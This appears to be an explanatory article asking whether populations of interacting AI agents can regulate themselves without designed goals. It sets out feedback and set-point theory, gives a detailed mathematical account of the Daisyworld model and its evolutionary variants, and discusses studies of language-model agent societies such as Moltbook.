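# Can populations of interacting AI systems regulate themselves without designed goals?

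## What self-regulation is and how to tell whether a population has it

Self-regulation is a system's ability to keep some quantity within limits despite outside disturbances, through responses that arise inside the system. The human body, for example, regulates its temperature by sweating and shivering. An AI population is a group of many AI systems that affect one another, directly or through something they share, with no single controller. Such a population might regulate a price, the stock of a shared resource, or the level of hostility in an online forum. The question is whether it could do so without designed goals, meaning that nobody built in the aim of keeping that quantity steady.

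A thermostat is designed to regulate temperature. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it switches the heating on whenever the room falls below that. In Daisyworld, a mathematical model from 1983, no one sets a target, but two kinds of flower keep a planet's temperature nearly constant just by growing where conditions suit them.

Some writers expect AI populations to stabilise too. Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* that freely interacting language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can develop norms that protect the group against bad behaviour. Others expect the opposite, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes agents that copy one another until the whole system fails.

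### Feedback, and values that nobody chose

In a feedback loop, a change in a quantity sets off a response that changes the quantity again. Negative feedback opposes the original change. When hares become plentiful, their food runs short, fewer young survive, and their numbers fall. Positive feedback amplifies the change, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Forcing is a push from outside the system, such as a cold night for a house, and the regulated variable is the quantity that stays nearly constant. An attractor is a state that a system returns to after a small disturbance, like a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. Homeostasis is self-regulation that holds a variable near one value, as the body does with its core temperature.

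How strongly a system regulates is a matter of degree, and a little algebra makes this concrete. Let $x$ be the distance of the variable from its usual value. Let $F$ be the forcing, measured by how far it would move the variable if nothing responded. Suppose the system pushes back by $g$ units for every unit of displacement. The variable then comes to rest where

$$x = F - gx, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{F}{1+g}.$$

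With $g = 3$, a cold spell that would have cooled a house by 8 degrees cools it by 2. With $g = 0$ there is no feedback and the house cools by the full 8. A value of $-0.5$ means positive feedback, and the house cools by 16. At $-1$ or below the variable has no stable resting place and runs away. (Real responses lag and run out of strength, so this is only a first approximation. A strong response that arrives late can produce swings of its own.)

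Negative feedback alone doesn't make a system homeostatic. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the hormone cortisol, where feedback damps swings in the blood level without holding it constant. The paper also lists five parts that a homeostatic mechanism in the body must have: a sensor, something that establishes the normal range, an error detector that compares the sensor's reading with that range, a controller, and effectors that carry out the correction. Engineers call the normal range a set point. In an engineered system, it is the value that the designer or operator wants, such as the speed a driver chooses for cruise control. In the body, according to the paper, nobody knows in most cases what generates the set-point signal, only that some systems behave as though there were one.

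A field of flowers would fail this five-part test because it has no error detector and nothing to compare the temperature with. That matters only if steadiness needs a target, and Fitzgerald and Bean (2018), in *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, argue that it doesn't. They imagine a house with no thermostat and a radiator with four elements, which switch on below 22, 20, 18 and 16°C respectively. On a mild day the house stays at 21 with one element running. When colder weather cools the house below 20, a second element starts, and the temperature may then stay at 19. Somebody chose the switching temperatures, but nobody chose 21 or 19, which result from the balance between the heat from the radiator and the heat lost through the walls.

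Fitzgerald and Bean also saw that fuel use relates differently to temperature in the two arrangements. In a town of thermostats, the warmer houses burn more fuel because their owners set a higher temperature, while in a town of four-element radiators, the colder houses burn more because they leak heat and their radiators work harder. The same reasoning applies to blood. Parathyroid hormone raises calcium levels, so if each person's body used the hormone to reach its own calcium target, people with more calcium should also have more of the hormone. Published data showed the opposite, with a correlation of −0.195 among 486 women and −0.120 among 460 men. Across calcium and glucose together, all ten correlations that Fitzgerald and Bean found had the opposite sign to the set-point prediction, though two were too weak to distinguish from zero.

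This is less decisive than it looks, because the test assumes that a body with a target reaches it. A controller that falls somewhat short of its target could produce the same pattern as the radiator. So the data are probably stronger evidence against exact targets than against targets of any kind. Even without the blood data, the radiator shows that a variable can stay fairly steady at a value nobody selected. From here on, "set point" means the value around which a variable stays, whether or not anyone chose it.

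### A stricter meaning of regulation

Some philosophers of biology think this usage is far too broad. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) point out that if regulation just means compensating for a disturbance, even a flask of chemicals at equilibrium regulates itself, since by Le Chatelier's principle it shifts to oppose any change imposed on it. They call this dynamic stability, in which the whole network absorbs the disturbance through the ordinary coupling of its parts. Ordinary negative feedback also counts as dynamic stability. When the end product of a chain of reactions builds up and slows the enzyme at the start, the enzyme is still one of the chain's working parts, and no separate part controls the process.

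Regulation proper, for Bich and colleagues, needs a specialised subsystem that acts on the rest. They set five requirements:

- The organism itself produces the subsystem.
- The subsystem runs independently of the processes it controls, on its own timescale.
- A specific change in conditions activates it, and a mere change in the amount of its own components does not.
- It shifts the organism from one working regime to another.
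- The new regime can cope with the new conditions.

Their clearest example is the set of genes that lets a bacterium digest lactose. A repressor protein, present in only about four copies per cell, blocks these genes. Lactose disables the repressor, but the genes also need a separate activating protein, which works only when glucose, the better fuel, is absent. The cell therefore switches to lactose when lactose is present and glucose is not. The repressor helps control which sugar the cell digests but does not digest any itself.

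Leite, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation in ecological systems*, found no study that proposed a specialised regulatory subsystem for an ecosystem. They analysed 14 reviews with both "regulation" (or a related word) and "ecosystem" in the title, along with two textbooks. Most of the cases were either regulation inside single organisms, such as marine bacteria that switch on their light-producing genes when crowded together, or dynamic stability and feedback, such as food shortage limiting the growth of a mammal population.

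Sixteen works found mostly by their titles are a small sample, and the result is better evidence of how ecologists use the word than of what ecosystems contain. But Leite and colleagues also suggest why the subsystem might be missing. A cell can set material aside for a regulator that is idle most of the time, because cells with good regulators outcompete the others. Ecosystems seem to have no such reserve, and there is no widely accepted account of how they could evolve one by natural selection. Leite and colleagues do propose one possible exception, which they have not yet worked out in detail. Some plants release airborne chemicals when insects chew them, and the chemicals attract predators of those insects. The sensor would be in the plant and the effector in the predator.

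"Self-regulation" below has the weaker meaning: any response from inside the system that keeps a variable within limits against forcing, with or without a specialised subsystem. The strict meaning would exclude Daisyworld and nearly every ecosystem by definition. However, the weaker meaning covers both a chemical flask and a bacterium, which hides a difference in performance that may matter a good deal. Bich and colleagues argue that a response spread across a network must pass through many local interactions, so it slows as the system grows, and it is harder to fit to the particular disturbance. Their argument draws on the theory of living cells and they report no measurements, but the concern extends naturally to populations of thousands or millions of AI agents.

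Even in the weaker sense, self-regulation requires the response to come from inside the population. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* suggests that mandatory security audits or regulatory intervention could interrupt a cascade of failures among agents and restore a stable state. These measures might work well, but they would not count as self-regulation because someone outside the population would be imposing them.

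### What "without designed goals" can mean

Order "without designed goals" can refer to quite different situations. In one, the members of the population have no goals at all. A daisy, for example, only grows or fails to grow.

In another, the members have goals, but none of their goals is about the shared variable. A fishing boat's owner wants to earn a living and has no view on how many fish the sea should hold. If fish become so scarce that trips stop making money, boats stay in harbour and the stock may recover, even though nobody was aiming for that.

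"Without designed goals" may also mean that nobody designed the interaction, as when one company's purchasing agents start dealing with another company's sales agents and no one has planned how the two will behave together. This is separate from whether the members have goals, since the parts of a thermostat have none even though an engineer decided how they fit together.

Language models fit at most the last two descriptions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model that takes instructions, together with software that lets it plan, act and observe the outcome in a loop. Developers also train the underlying models to get better at carrying out long plans, often by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check. Such an agent starts with an aim from its prompt and habits from its training. If someone prompts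 every agent to conserve the shared resource, that person has designed the regulation.

Language models given no goals still have habits learned from human writing. Lai and colleagues came about as close to goal-free language models as seems practical. They ran ten Claude 2.1 agents through a simulated cocktail party of 30 rounds, with no assigned roles, relationships or objectives. Over time the agents talked to fewer and more familiar partners. Nobody had instructed them to do this, but Lai and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating the human preference for similar company. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) calls the units of such populations "compressed socio-cognitive systems", which describes the difficulty well. If a group of language models shares a resource sensibly, the restraint may have emerged from their interaction, or the models may have learned it from human writing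 about sharing.

### Four questions and a control

Any claim that a population regulates itself should therefore come with answers to four questions:

- Which variable stays nearly constant?
- What forcing acts on it?
- Which response opposes that forcing?
- Who or what put the response there?

The question about forcing is easy to skip. A parked car keeps a perfectly constant speed, and this tells us nothing about its cruise control. As for the origin of the response, it might be a programmer, a prompt, the training data, natural selection, or the way the members happen to fit together, and only some of these would support the hope of order without design. (Whether the steady state is a good one is a further matter. Sellers' software could hold a price very steady at a level that hurts buyers.)

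Even with all four answers, one needs a comparison. Modell and colleagues describe a regulated variable as one that stays within a narrower range than it would without regulation, so one has to observe the system without regulation. The basic control is to run the same system under the same forcing with the feedback cut. In the radiator house, this means locking the heater at one element and waiting for an equally cold night. If the house now cools by 8 degrees instead of 2, the heater was regulating the temperature. If it still cools by only 2, thick walls were keeping the temperature steady.

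In an AI population, an experimenter could hide the shared variable from the agents or replay their actions from an undisturbed run, so that they keep acting but can't react to the forcing. Hiding the variable usually isolates that reaction better, because replayed agents also stop responding to everything else.

A study of Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, shows how much depends on this control. In *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They scored each post for directive language, which tells others to do something, by counting matches with 38 text patterns. Each standard deviation increase in a post's score was associated with about 14% higher odds that a reply was corrective, meaning that it discouraged or cautioned. When Manik and Wang randomly shuffled the "corrective"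 labels among the comments, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

Directive language is a candidate variable, and the corrective reply is a candidate response. The forcing is less clear, because nobody disturbed the system from outside and observed the result. It is also unclear where the response comes from. Developers commonly train language models to be wary of risky instructions, and that training could produce cautious replies without any influence from the society of agents.

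The evidence is weakest for the last step in the feedback loop, where correction changes behaviour. Manik and Wang looked at 32 threads that contained directive language before the first corrective reply, and found that the typical thread had less of it afterwards. But because they chose threads that already contained directive language, its level would tend to fall even without correction. When they followed individual agents after a correction, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Manik and Wang say that the patterns do not establish causality. Shuffling the labels can show that correction and directive language occur together, but it does not test whether correction reduces directive language. To test that, someone would have to hide the corrective replies from the agents in a random half of the threads and see whether directive language rises higher there than in the rest.

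## How Daisyworld holds its temperature steady

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things, together with the air, oceans and rocks, keep the Earth fit for life. The hypothesis offered an explanation for the planet's mild climate. The Sun has warmed by about 25% since the Earth formed, as Dyke (2009) notes in *The Daisyworld Control System*, yet global temperatures have stayed remarkably stable. The biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that regulating a planet would take foresight, which bacteria and trees don't have. Lovelock invented Daisyworld to answer them, as Lenton and Lovelock (2001) recount in *Daisyworld revisited*.

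The equations first appeared in Watson and Lovelock's *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (1983). Daisyworld is a grey, cloudless planet with almost no greenhouse effect, and its star slowly brightens. Its only life is two types of daisy, one black and one white, which are otherwise identical. Watson and Lovelock warned that this was a fictional world and that they were not trying to model the Earth.

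### The equations

The model starts with how daisies spread and die:

$$\frac{d\alpha_w}{dt} = \alpha_w\,[\alpha_g\,\beta(T_w) - \gamma], \qquad \frac{d\alpha_b}{dt} = \alpha_b\,[\alpha_g\,\beta(T_b) - \gamma].$$

Here $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_b$ are the fractions of the planet under white and black daisies, and $\alpha_g = 1 - \alpha_w - \alpha_b$ is the bare fraction. The growth rate is $\beta$, and the death rate is $\gamma$. Growth is proportional to the bare fraction because new daisies need somewhere to grow, so crowding slows both types equally.

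Growth depends on the temperature $T$ where the daisy stands, in kelvin:

$$\beta(T) = 1 - \left(\frac{T - 295.5}{17.5}\right)^2.$$

Daisy growth peaks at 1 when the temperature is 295.5 K (22.5°C), falls to zero at 278 K (5°C) and 313 K (40°C), and stays at zero beyond those limits.

The planet's albedo $A$, the share of sunlight it reflects, is the average over its three surfaces:

$$A = \alpha_w A_w + \alpha_b A_b + \alpha_g A_g,$$

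where $A_w$, $A_b$ and $A_g$ are the albedos of white daisies, black daisies and bare ground. Dark surfaces absorb more light, so they are warmer than the planet as a whole, and pale ones are cooler. For any surface $i$,

$$T_i^4 = T_p^4 + q\,(A - A_i),$$

where $T_p$ is the temperature of the planet and $q$ measures how well the surfaces are insulated from one another. A large $q$ lets black and white patches differ a lot in temperature, and at $q = 0$ they don't differ at all.

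Finally, the planet radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

$$\sigma T_p^4 = S L\,(1 - A).$$

The left side is the heat a warm body gives off, where $\sigma = 5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ W m⁻² K⁻⁴ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. On the right, $L$ is the star's luminosity, and $S = 917$ W m⁻² is the sunlight that arrives when $L = 1$. This is far more than the Earth receives on average, which makes up for the missing greenhouse effect.

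These relations form a loop. Daisy cover determines the albedo, the albedo determines the planet's temperature and the local temperatures, and the local temperatures determine growth, which changes the cover. The only optimal temperature in the model, 295.5 K, is the one at which an individual daisy grows fastest, and no equation compares the planet's temperature with it.

### A worked case

Watson and Lovelock used a death rate of 0.3, albedos of 0.25 for black daisies, 0.5 for bare ground and 0.75 for white daisies, and insulation equivalent to $q = 2.06 \times 10^9$ K⁴. They mostly solved the model by computer, but in 1994 Saunders published an exact solution, which Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) explain in their review *Daisyworld*. The solution starts from the case where both types of daisy are present and their cover has stopped changing.

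Each type must then grow exactly as fast as it dies, so the two growth rates are equal, with $\alpha_g\beta(T_w) = \gamma = \alpha_g\beta(T_b)$. But black daisies are always warmer than white ones. Since the growth curve is a symmetrical hump, the two temperatures must lie equally far from its peak, one on each side.

How far? Subtracting the white daisies' temperature equation from the black daisies' gives

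$$T_b^4 - T_w^4 = q\,(A_w - A_b) = 1.03 \times 10^9 \text{ K}^4,$$

which puts them 5 K either side of the optimum, at 300.5 K and 290.5 K. The growth rate is therefore $1 - (5/17.5)^2 = 0.918$. The bare fraction is $0.3/0.918 = 0.327$, and daisies cover the remaining 0.673 of the planet. The luminosity hasn't entered the calculation yet, so all of these numbers stay the same however bright the star is, as long as both types survive.

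What luminosity changes is the mix of black and white. Combining the black daisies' temperature with the energy balance gives

$$T_b^4 = q\,(A - 0.25) + \frac{SL}{\sigma}(1 - A),$$

in which only $A$ is unknown. At $L = 1$ the solution is $A = 0.532$, which takes 40% white cover and 27% black and puts the planet at 295.0 K. A bare planet would be at 299.9 K. At $L = 1.2$ the albedo is 0.619, and the planet's temperature is 293.2 K, against 313.9 K for a bare one. The table also includes the two luminosities at which one type disappears.

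| Luminosity | Bare planet | Daisyworld | White cover | Black cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 278 K | 298.9 K | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 299.9 K | 295.0 K | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 | 313.9 K | 293.2 K | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 1.36 | 324 K | 292.2 K | 0.67 | 0 |

(Saunders gave the limits of coexistence as 0.75 and 1.38. A star about 1.5% weaker at $L = 1$ would account for the difference.)

A bare planet warms by about 46 degrees over this range, while Daisyworld's temperature changes by less than 7. Watson and Lovelock also removed the feedback from the model by replacing the black and white daisies with grey ones that have the same albedo as the soil. The grey daisies still grew and died, but the planet's temperature was exactly that of a lifeless one. In Lenton and Lovelock's version, grey daisies survived over a luminosity range of 0.37, and black and white ones over a range of 0.82.

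### Why the planet cools as its sun brightens

Daisyworld gets colder as its sun gets stronger. This is the table's oddest result, because simple negative feedback would only reduce the warming. In Daisyworld, the correction seems to overshoot permanently.

The explanation is that the daisies' local temperatures are what stay constant. The planet's temperature is a by-product. Black patches sit at 300.5 K and white patches at 290.5 K, and the same equations put the bare ground very close to 295.5 K, whatever the sun is doing. The planet's temperature is almost exactly the average of the three, weighted by area:

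$$T_p \approx 295.5 + 5\,(\alpha_b - \alpha_w).$$

As the sun gets stronger, white daisies spread and black ones decline. The average temperature falls because the cooler white patches cover more of the planet, even though no individual patch gets colder.

Suppose the star brightened overnight from $L = 1$ to $L = 1.2$. Before any daisy responded, the planet would warm to about 309 K. The black daisies, at nearly 314 K, would stop growing, while the white ones, at about 305 K, could still grow at 0.71 of the maximum rate. The black daisies would die back and the white ones would spread into the space they left, reflecting more light and cooling the planet and the daisies. This would continue until the growth rates of the two kinds matched again.

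Nothing stops the process halfway. Dividing each growth equation by its own cover and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\alpha_w}{\alpha_b} = \alpha_g\,[\beta(T_w) - \beta(T_b)].$$

The ratio of white to black daisies keeps changing as long as their growth rates differ at all, so even a small remaining temperature error keeps producing a correction. Engineers get the same effect by making a controller respond to accumulated error as well as current error. In Daisyworld, reproduction provides this accumulation without an added mechanism, because the size of a population reflects its past growth.

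### Rein control

The neuroscientist Manfred Clynes proposed in the 1960s that the body controls many of its variables with pairs of opposed signals. He compared them to a horse's reins, which can pull but can't push, and the arrangement is called rein control. A gland can release a hormone but can't release a negative amount of it, so raising and lowering blood sugar takes two hormones, glucagon and insulin. One rein is enough if disturbances always push the variable in the same direction. For example, a heater alone can keep a room at 22.5°C if it is always colder outside.

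Black daisies warm Daisyworld, and white daisies cool it. Because the two also compete for bare ground, each spreads partly by taking space from the other. Wood and colleagues call this antagonistic rein control.

The original model mixes this mechanism with a lot of other detail, and Harvey (2004), in *Homeostasis and rein control*, stripped most of it away. In Harvey's version black and white daisies grow in separate beds, with heat leaking from the warmer bed to the cooler one:

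$$T_b = SL(1 - A_b) - D\,(T_b - T_w), \qquad T_w = SL(1 - A_w) + D\,(T_b - T_w).$$

$A_b$ and $A_w$ are now the albedos of whole beds, soil included, and $D$ is the strength of the leak. (The physics is a toy, with sunlight measured directly in degrees.) There is no breeding or competition either. The cover of each bed simply moves towards a value that depends on its temperature,

$$H(T) = \max\left\{1 - \frac{2\,|T - T_{\text{opt}}|}{R},\; 0\right\},$$

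a pointed hat with its peak at the optimum $T_{\text{opt}}$ and a brim $R$ degrees wide.

As the sun slowly brightens from a cold start, the black bed reaches the cold edge of the hat, where a few daisies appear and warm it. The warmth allows more daisies to grow, which warm the bed further. This positive feedback carries the bed up one side of the hat and over the peak. On the far side, extra warmth reduces the daisy cover, so the feedback becomes negative and the bed settles. From then on, a brighter sun means fewer black daisies and less warming from them. The white bed settles on the cold side of the hat, where a brighter sun means more white daisies and more cooling.

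This version also regulates, but its temperature rises slightly as the sun brightens. Dyke built an intermediate model in which two beds of daisies compete for a shared resource, and the planet stayed at exactly 22.5°C while both daisies were present. Competition makes the two growth rates equal, so one bed's temperature is as far above the optimum as the other's is below it. Because the beds are the same size, the average equals the optimum. The cooling under a brighter sun therefore comes from the original model's rule for local temperatures, and regulation doesn't depend on that rule.

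### Where regulation stops

Above a luminosity of about 1.36, the black daisies are gone and the white ones regulate alone. The planet now warms as the sun brightens, though more slowly than a bare one would. At about 1.48, the white daisies themselves reach 295.5 K, and their cover reaches its maximum of 70%. Further warming slows their growth. For a while, the loss of cover is small enough for a new balance to form, but at about 1.56, each lost patch warms the remaining daisies enough to kill more of them. The population collapses, and the planet's temperature jumps from roughly 304 K to 335 K.

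Dimming the sun slightly doesn't undo this. White seedlings on the bare planet would be only a few degrees cooler than the hot ground around them, so they can't start growing until the luminosity falls to about 1.21. Between 1.21 and 1.56 the planet has two stable states, one with life and one without, and which one it is in depends on its history. This is called hysteresis. A smaller loop exists at the cold end, where black daisies first appear at 0.71 but, once established, survive down to 0.62. (Lenton and Lovelock give 1.16, 1.50, 0.68 and 0.60 for these four thresholds, with a star about 4% stronger at $L = 1$.) Watson and Lovelock expected the transitions to be less abrupt on a round planet, since daisies could survive near the poles after the rest of the surface had become too hot.

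Lenton and Lovelock also killed half the daisies at each luminosity to find how close to the edge of the range such a shock becomes dangerous. Over most of the range, the planet's temperature largely recovered within two cycles of the population equations. Near the hot edge, the same recovery took 11 cycles. At a slightly higher luminosity (1.35 on their scale, well short of 1.50), halving the population caused a total collapse. The average temperature barely reflected this growing fragility, because it was still well within the range that suits daisies.

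In Harvey's version, making the daisies hardier can narrow the range of luminosity over which they survive. When Dyke let both types tolerate a wider range of temperatures, that range shrank from 0.81–1.40 to 0.83–1.31. At the hot edge, only the white daisies help by cooling the planet, but hardier black daisies also stay alive there and keep warming it. Dyke and Harvey (2005), in *Hysteresis and the Limits of Homeostasis*, found the same effect in a simulated pair of cable cars joined by a spring. Each car has a solar-powered motor that can only pull it up its own side of a valley, and together they track a moving light. With more tolerant solar panels, the car that should have been idle kept pulling the wrong way.

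Regulation by the two types together also depends on how freely heat flows between patches. If it flows perfectly ($q = 0$), every surface has the same temperature, so black and white daisies always grow at the same rate and the balance between them doesn't shift. If it doesn't flow at all ($q = SL/\sigma$), the average albedo cancels out of the local temperature equation. Each patch's temperature then depends only on its own colour and the sun, and a field of white daisies doesn't cool its neighbours. So the two types must differ in how the environment affects them, but share enough of it for one type to affect the other. Watson and Lovelock's value of $q$ is about an eighth of the no-flow limit at $L = 1$.

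### Delay, and the claim of chaos

The daisies described so far respond to the current temperature. If they respond with a lag, they keep spreading after the need has passed, and the temperature can overshoot. In a 1992 analysis summarised by Wood and colleagues, De Gregorio and colleagues studied models in which growth depended on past temperatures. Daisyworld still settled into a steady state if the most recent temperatures counted most and the influence of older ones faded, even with a very long memory. But when temperatures from a particular time in the past counted most, the steady state could give way to permanent, regular swings.

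With the sun at its ideal strength, the swings began when the response time was roughly $1/[\gamma(1-\gamma)]$, where $\gamma$ is the death rate. For a death rate of 0.3, this is 4.8 time units, not much longer than a daisy's average life of 3.3 units. A delay of a generation or two is therefore enough to make the temperature oscillate instead of holding steady.

Modelers don't have to add a lag of this sort explicitly. Nevison and colleagues (1999) gave the planet a heat capacity, so that it took time to warm up and cool down, and the two-daisy model oscillated indefinitely. But von Bloh and colleagues saw no such oscillation when they spread many shades of daisy over a two-dimensional surface that also had a heat capacity. Wood and colleagues infer that heat capacity alone creates too short a lag in that setting.

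Zeng and colleagues (1990) went further and argued that Daisyworld was more likely to behave chaotically than to regulate itself. They had replaced the continuous growth equations with a version that advanced one generation at a time, and had multiplied the growth rate by an extra factor. Equations of that form are known to produce chaos when growth is fast. Jascourt and Raymond, and independently Maddock, showed that these changes caused the chaos. It occurred only when the birth rate was about four times the original, the temperature jumped once per generation, although heat flows continuously, and daisies across the whole planet boomed and crashed in step. Even then, the temperature stayed near a steady value on average.

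Very long delays might still produce irregular behaviour, but Watson and Lovelock's original model isn't chaotic. The dispute is a useful warning about populations that update all at once in discrete steps, as software often does.

### What the modellers built in

Three of the four questions from the previous section now have answers. The regulated variable is temperature (strictly, the temperature of each type of daisy), the forcing is the brightening star, and the response is the shift between black and white daisies. The fourth question is who or what put the response there, and the main criticism of Daisyworld is that Watson and Lovelock built it into the model.

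A black daisy warms both itself and the planet, which helps the daisy when the planet is cold. A white daisy cools both, which helps it when the planet is hot. Natural selection therefore favours whichever colour corrects the temperature. Lenton and Lovelock accept that this makes the model a special case, and Wood and colleagues add that the case isn't particularly common in the real world. Dyke states the more general objection that perhaps the modellers selected only those feedbacks that would produce stability, and homeostasis would vanish if they included the others.

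Weber (2001), in *On homeostasis in Daisyworld*, made the same complaint mathematically. He traced the regulation to the assumption that differences in colour fix the differences in local temperature, and the requirement that both types of daisy grow equally fast at equilibrium. Together they tie the planet's temperature to its albedo in advance. They also make local temperatures independent of sunlight, and Weber saw no parallel to this on the real Earth. Weber and Robinson (2004), in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, also found the assumption about colour and local temperature essential to holding the planet near a set point.

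Watson and Lovelock had anticipated part of this and tried to make their own model fail. They let white clouds form above the black daisies, in the warm air rising from them. Black daisies were still warmer than white ones, but now both types cooled the planet. The white daisies died out because the black ones coped better with the cold. The remaining daisies still regulated the temperature, but kept it below the optimum.

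Daisyworld's temperature holds steady because the daisies' growth curve is hump-shaped. Whether the daisies warm or cool the planet, the temperature eventually reaches a side of the curve where more daisies mean slower growth, which counteracts the change. Harvey reached the same conclusion from the simplified version, where a hat-shaped response produced regulation with either positive or negative feedback. Watson and Lovelock thought it safe to assume such a curve because every organism has temperatures that are too hot and too cold for it.

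This seems a good reply to the claim that everything depends on the chosen sign, but the version with clouds achieves less than the full model. It lacks one of the two reins, and the planet settles at a temperature that is not the best for its daisies. Keeping both types close to the temperature where they grow best does depend on the lucky match between what helps a daisy and what corrects the planet's temperature. Modellers have since tested that match by letting the daisies evolve, which allows cheats to emerge, and by assigning the organisms' effects at random.

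The model answers Doolittle and Dawkins, since the temperature stays steady without any daisy planning it. The equations can't settle how often what benefits individuals also stabilises the whole system. The fishing fleet from the previous section shows how easily this match can fail. Self-interest kept the boats in harbour when fish were scarce, but if scarcity raises the price of fish fast enough, even the last fish are profitable to catch, and the same self-interest leads the boats to fish the sea empty.

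## What happens to Daisyworld when the daisies evolve

In the original Daisyworld, a daisy's colour and the temperature at which it grows best are fixed. Natural selection can change the proportions of black and white daisies, but no new kinds appear. Since the late 1980s, modellers have lifted these restrictions one at a time. In some of the resulting models the planet's temperature still holds steady, in others it changes with the sun's brightness, and in one all life dies out.

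### Daisies without pigment

Wood and colleagues recount an apparent weakness that Richard Dawkins pointed out in 1983. Making pigment takes energy, so a daisy that made none could put that energy into growth and still benefit from the climate that the coloured daisies maintained. Such a daisy is called a cheat. The term also covers types that benefit from a regulated environment while making it worse, and these turn out to be more dangerous. If cheats always outgrow the other daisies, regulation should disappear along with the pigment.

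Lovelock tested this by adding grey daisies, which are the colour of bare soil and so have no effect on the temperature, and giving them a 5% growth advantage. Daisyworld still regulated its temperature. Lenton and Lovelock found that life lasted over exactly the same range of luminosity as before, and that small changes in sunlight moved the temperature slightly less.

The grey daisies don't take over because pigment adds more to a daisy's growth than making it takes away. Suppose grey daisies covered the whole planet at luminosity 1.1. The temperature would be that of a bare planet, 307 K, and they would grow at 0.56 of the maximum rate. A white seedling would be about 4.5 degrees cooler because of its colour, and would grow at 0.84. The grey daisies would need a growth advantage of about 50% to keep it out. They do best when a bare planet would already be close to the ideal temperature,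 because daisies then need little warming or cooling.

Dawkins's objection would succeed if pigment did a daisy more harm than good. Lenton and Lovelock accept this and think regulation can only come from traits that do the individuals carrying them more good than harm.

Letting colour evolve does not disrupt regulation either, provided that mutation keeps up with the brightening sun. Lenton and Lovelock started one planet with only grey daisies, whose albedo could mutate in steps of 0.05. As the sun brightened, successively paler daisies replaced one another, and the temperature stayed a little above the optimum until the palest permitted shade overheated at a luminosity of 1.5. When they allowed daisies to evolve to reflect all sunlight, regulation lasted up to a luminosity of 3.2, where a bare planet would be at 130°C. But in ten runs with mutation a tenth as likely, the outcome depended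 largely on chance. One run produced every paler shade up to the original limit, while in two others no new shade became common and life ended at a luminosity of about 1.1.

### Adapting to the heat instead

The daisies described so far can only alter their environment. A change in the temperature at which they grow best would instead adapt them to it. People in a cold office have both options. They can turn up the heating, which changes the shared environment, or put on a jumper, which adapts only the wearer. Once everyone has a warm enough jumper, nobody has much reason to turn up the heating.

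Keeling took a large step in this direction in 1991 with a plant he called kudzu, which Wood and colleagues describe in their review. Kudzu has the same albedo and the same shape of growth curve as a black daisy, but its growth peaks at 33°C instead of 22.5°C. Under a fairly weak sun, where black daisies would normally dominate, kudzu outgrew them on the warm, dark patches and wiped them out. A black daisy grows more slowly once its patch passes 22.5°C, which limits how far it heats the planet. Kudzu doesn't slow down until 33°C, so it pushed the temperature up and killed the white daisies at a lower luminosity than usual. On its own, kudzu could regulate the temperature only weakly, and eventually all life died.

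Lenton and Lovelock reply that anyone can engineer a plant that wrecks Daisyworld, and that what matters is whether natural selection would produce it. Kudzu arrives fully formed and grows best at a temperature 10.5 degrees away from every other plant's optimum. They tried a smaller change, adding black daisies that grow best at 27.5°C and white ones that grow best at 17.5°C, the temperatures that each colour normally experiences. With the original types also present, life lasted over the same range of luminosity as before. When Saunders had earlier replaced the original types with the altered ones, the range had shrunk. The original types evidently matter because, as the sun brightens, the original white daisies gradually take over from the white ones that grow best in cooler conditions.

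Robertson and Robinson (1998) posed a more serious challenge in *Darwinian Daisyworld*. They let each daisy's preferred temperature evolve towards the prevailing temperature, and regulation disappeared. As the sun brightened, the black daisies came to prefer more heat, so white daisies did not replace them.

This follows from the growth equations. The mix of colours shifts only while the two types grow at different rates. If each type evolves to grow best at the temperature of its own patch, both growth rates rise to 1. The sun can then brighten without changing the mix, so nothing corrects the temperature. The daisies flourish at any temperature, but they no longer control it.

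At any temperature, though, is the problem. Lenton and Lovelock objected in 2000 that Robertson and Robinson's daisies could thrive near absolute zero. Chemistry puts limits on what an organism can adapt to, and Lenton and Lovelock added such a limit to the growth rate:

$$\beta(T) = \left[1 - k\,(T - T_{\text{opt}})^2\right]\left[1 - k'\,(T_{\text{opt}} - T_{\text{ideal}})^2\right].$$

The bracket with $k$ measures how well a daisy's preferred temperature, $T_{\text{opt}}$, matches its actual temperature. The bracket with $k'$ measures how well a daisy with that preference can grow at best, given an ideal temperature $T_{\text{ideal}}$ set by chemistry. If $k'$ equals the original $k$ and the ideal is 22.5°C, a daisy perfectly adapted to 35°C grows at 0.49 of the maximum rate at that temperature.

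This restored regulation. Once a daisy has adapted fully, $T_{\text{opt}} = T$ and its growth rate becomes $1 - k'\,(T - T_{\text{ideal}})^2$. This is another hump-shaped curve with a fixed peak, so the competition between colours can resume.

Lenton and Lovelock tested how well several variants regulated temperature by making the sun's strength fluctuate slightly and comparing how much the temperature changed with and without daisies. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the daisies make no difference, and a higher ratio means a steadier temperature.

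| Variant | Width of luminosity range with life | Average ratio of a bare planet's temperature swing to the swing with daisies |
|---|---|---|
| Soil-coloured daisies only | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Original black and white | 0.82 | 4.9 |
| Black, white and grey cheats | 0.82 | 6.0 |
| Colour mutates within the original limits | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Preferred temperature adapts, with limits | 1.81 | 1.4 |

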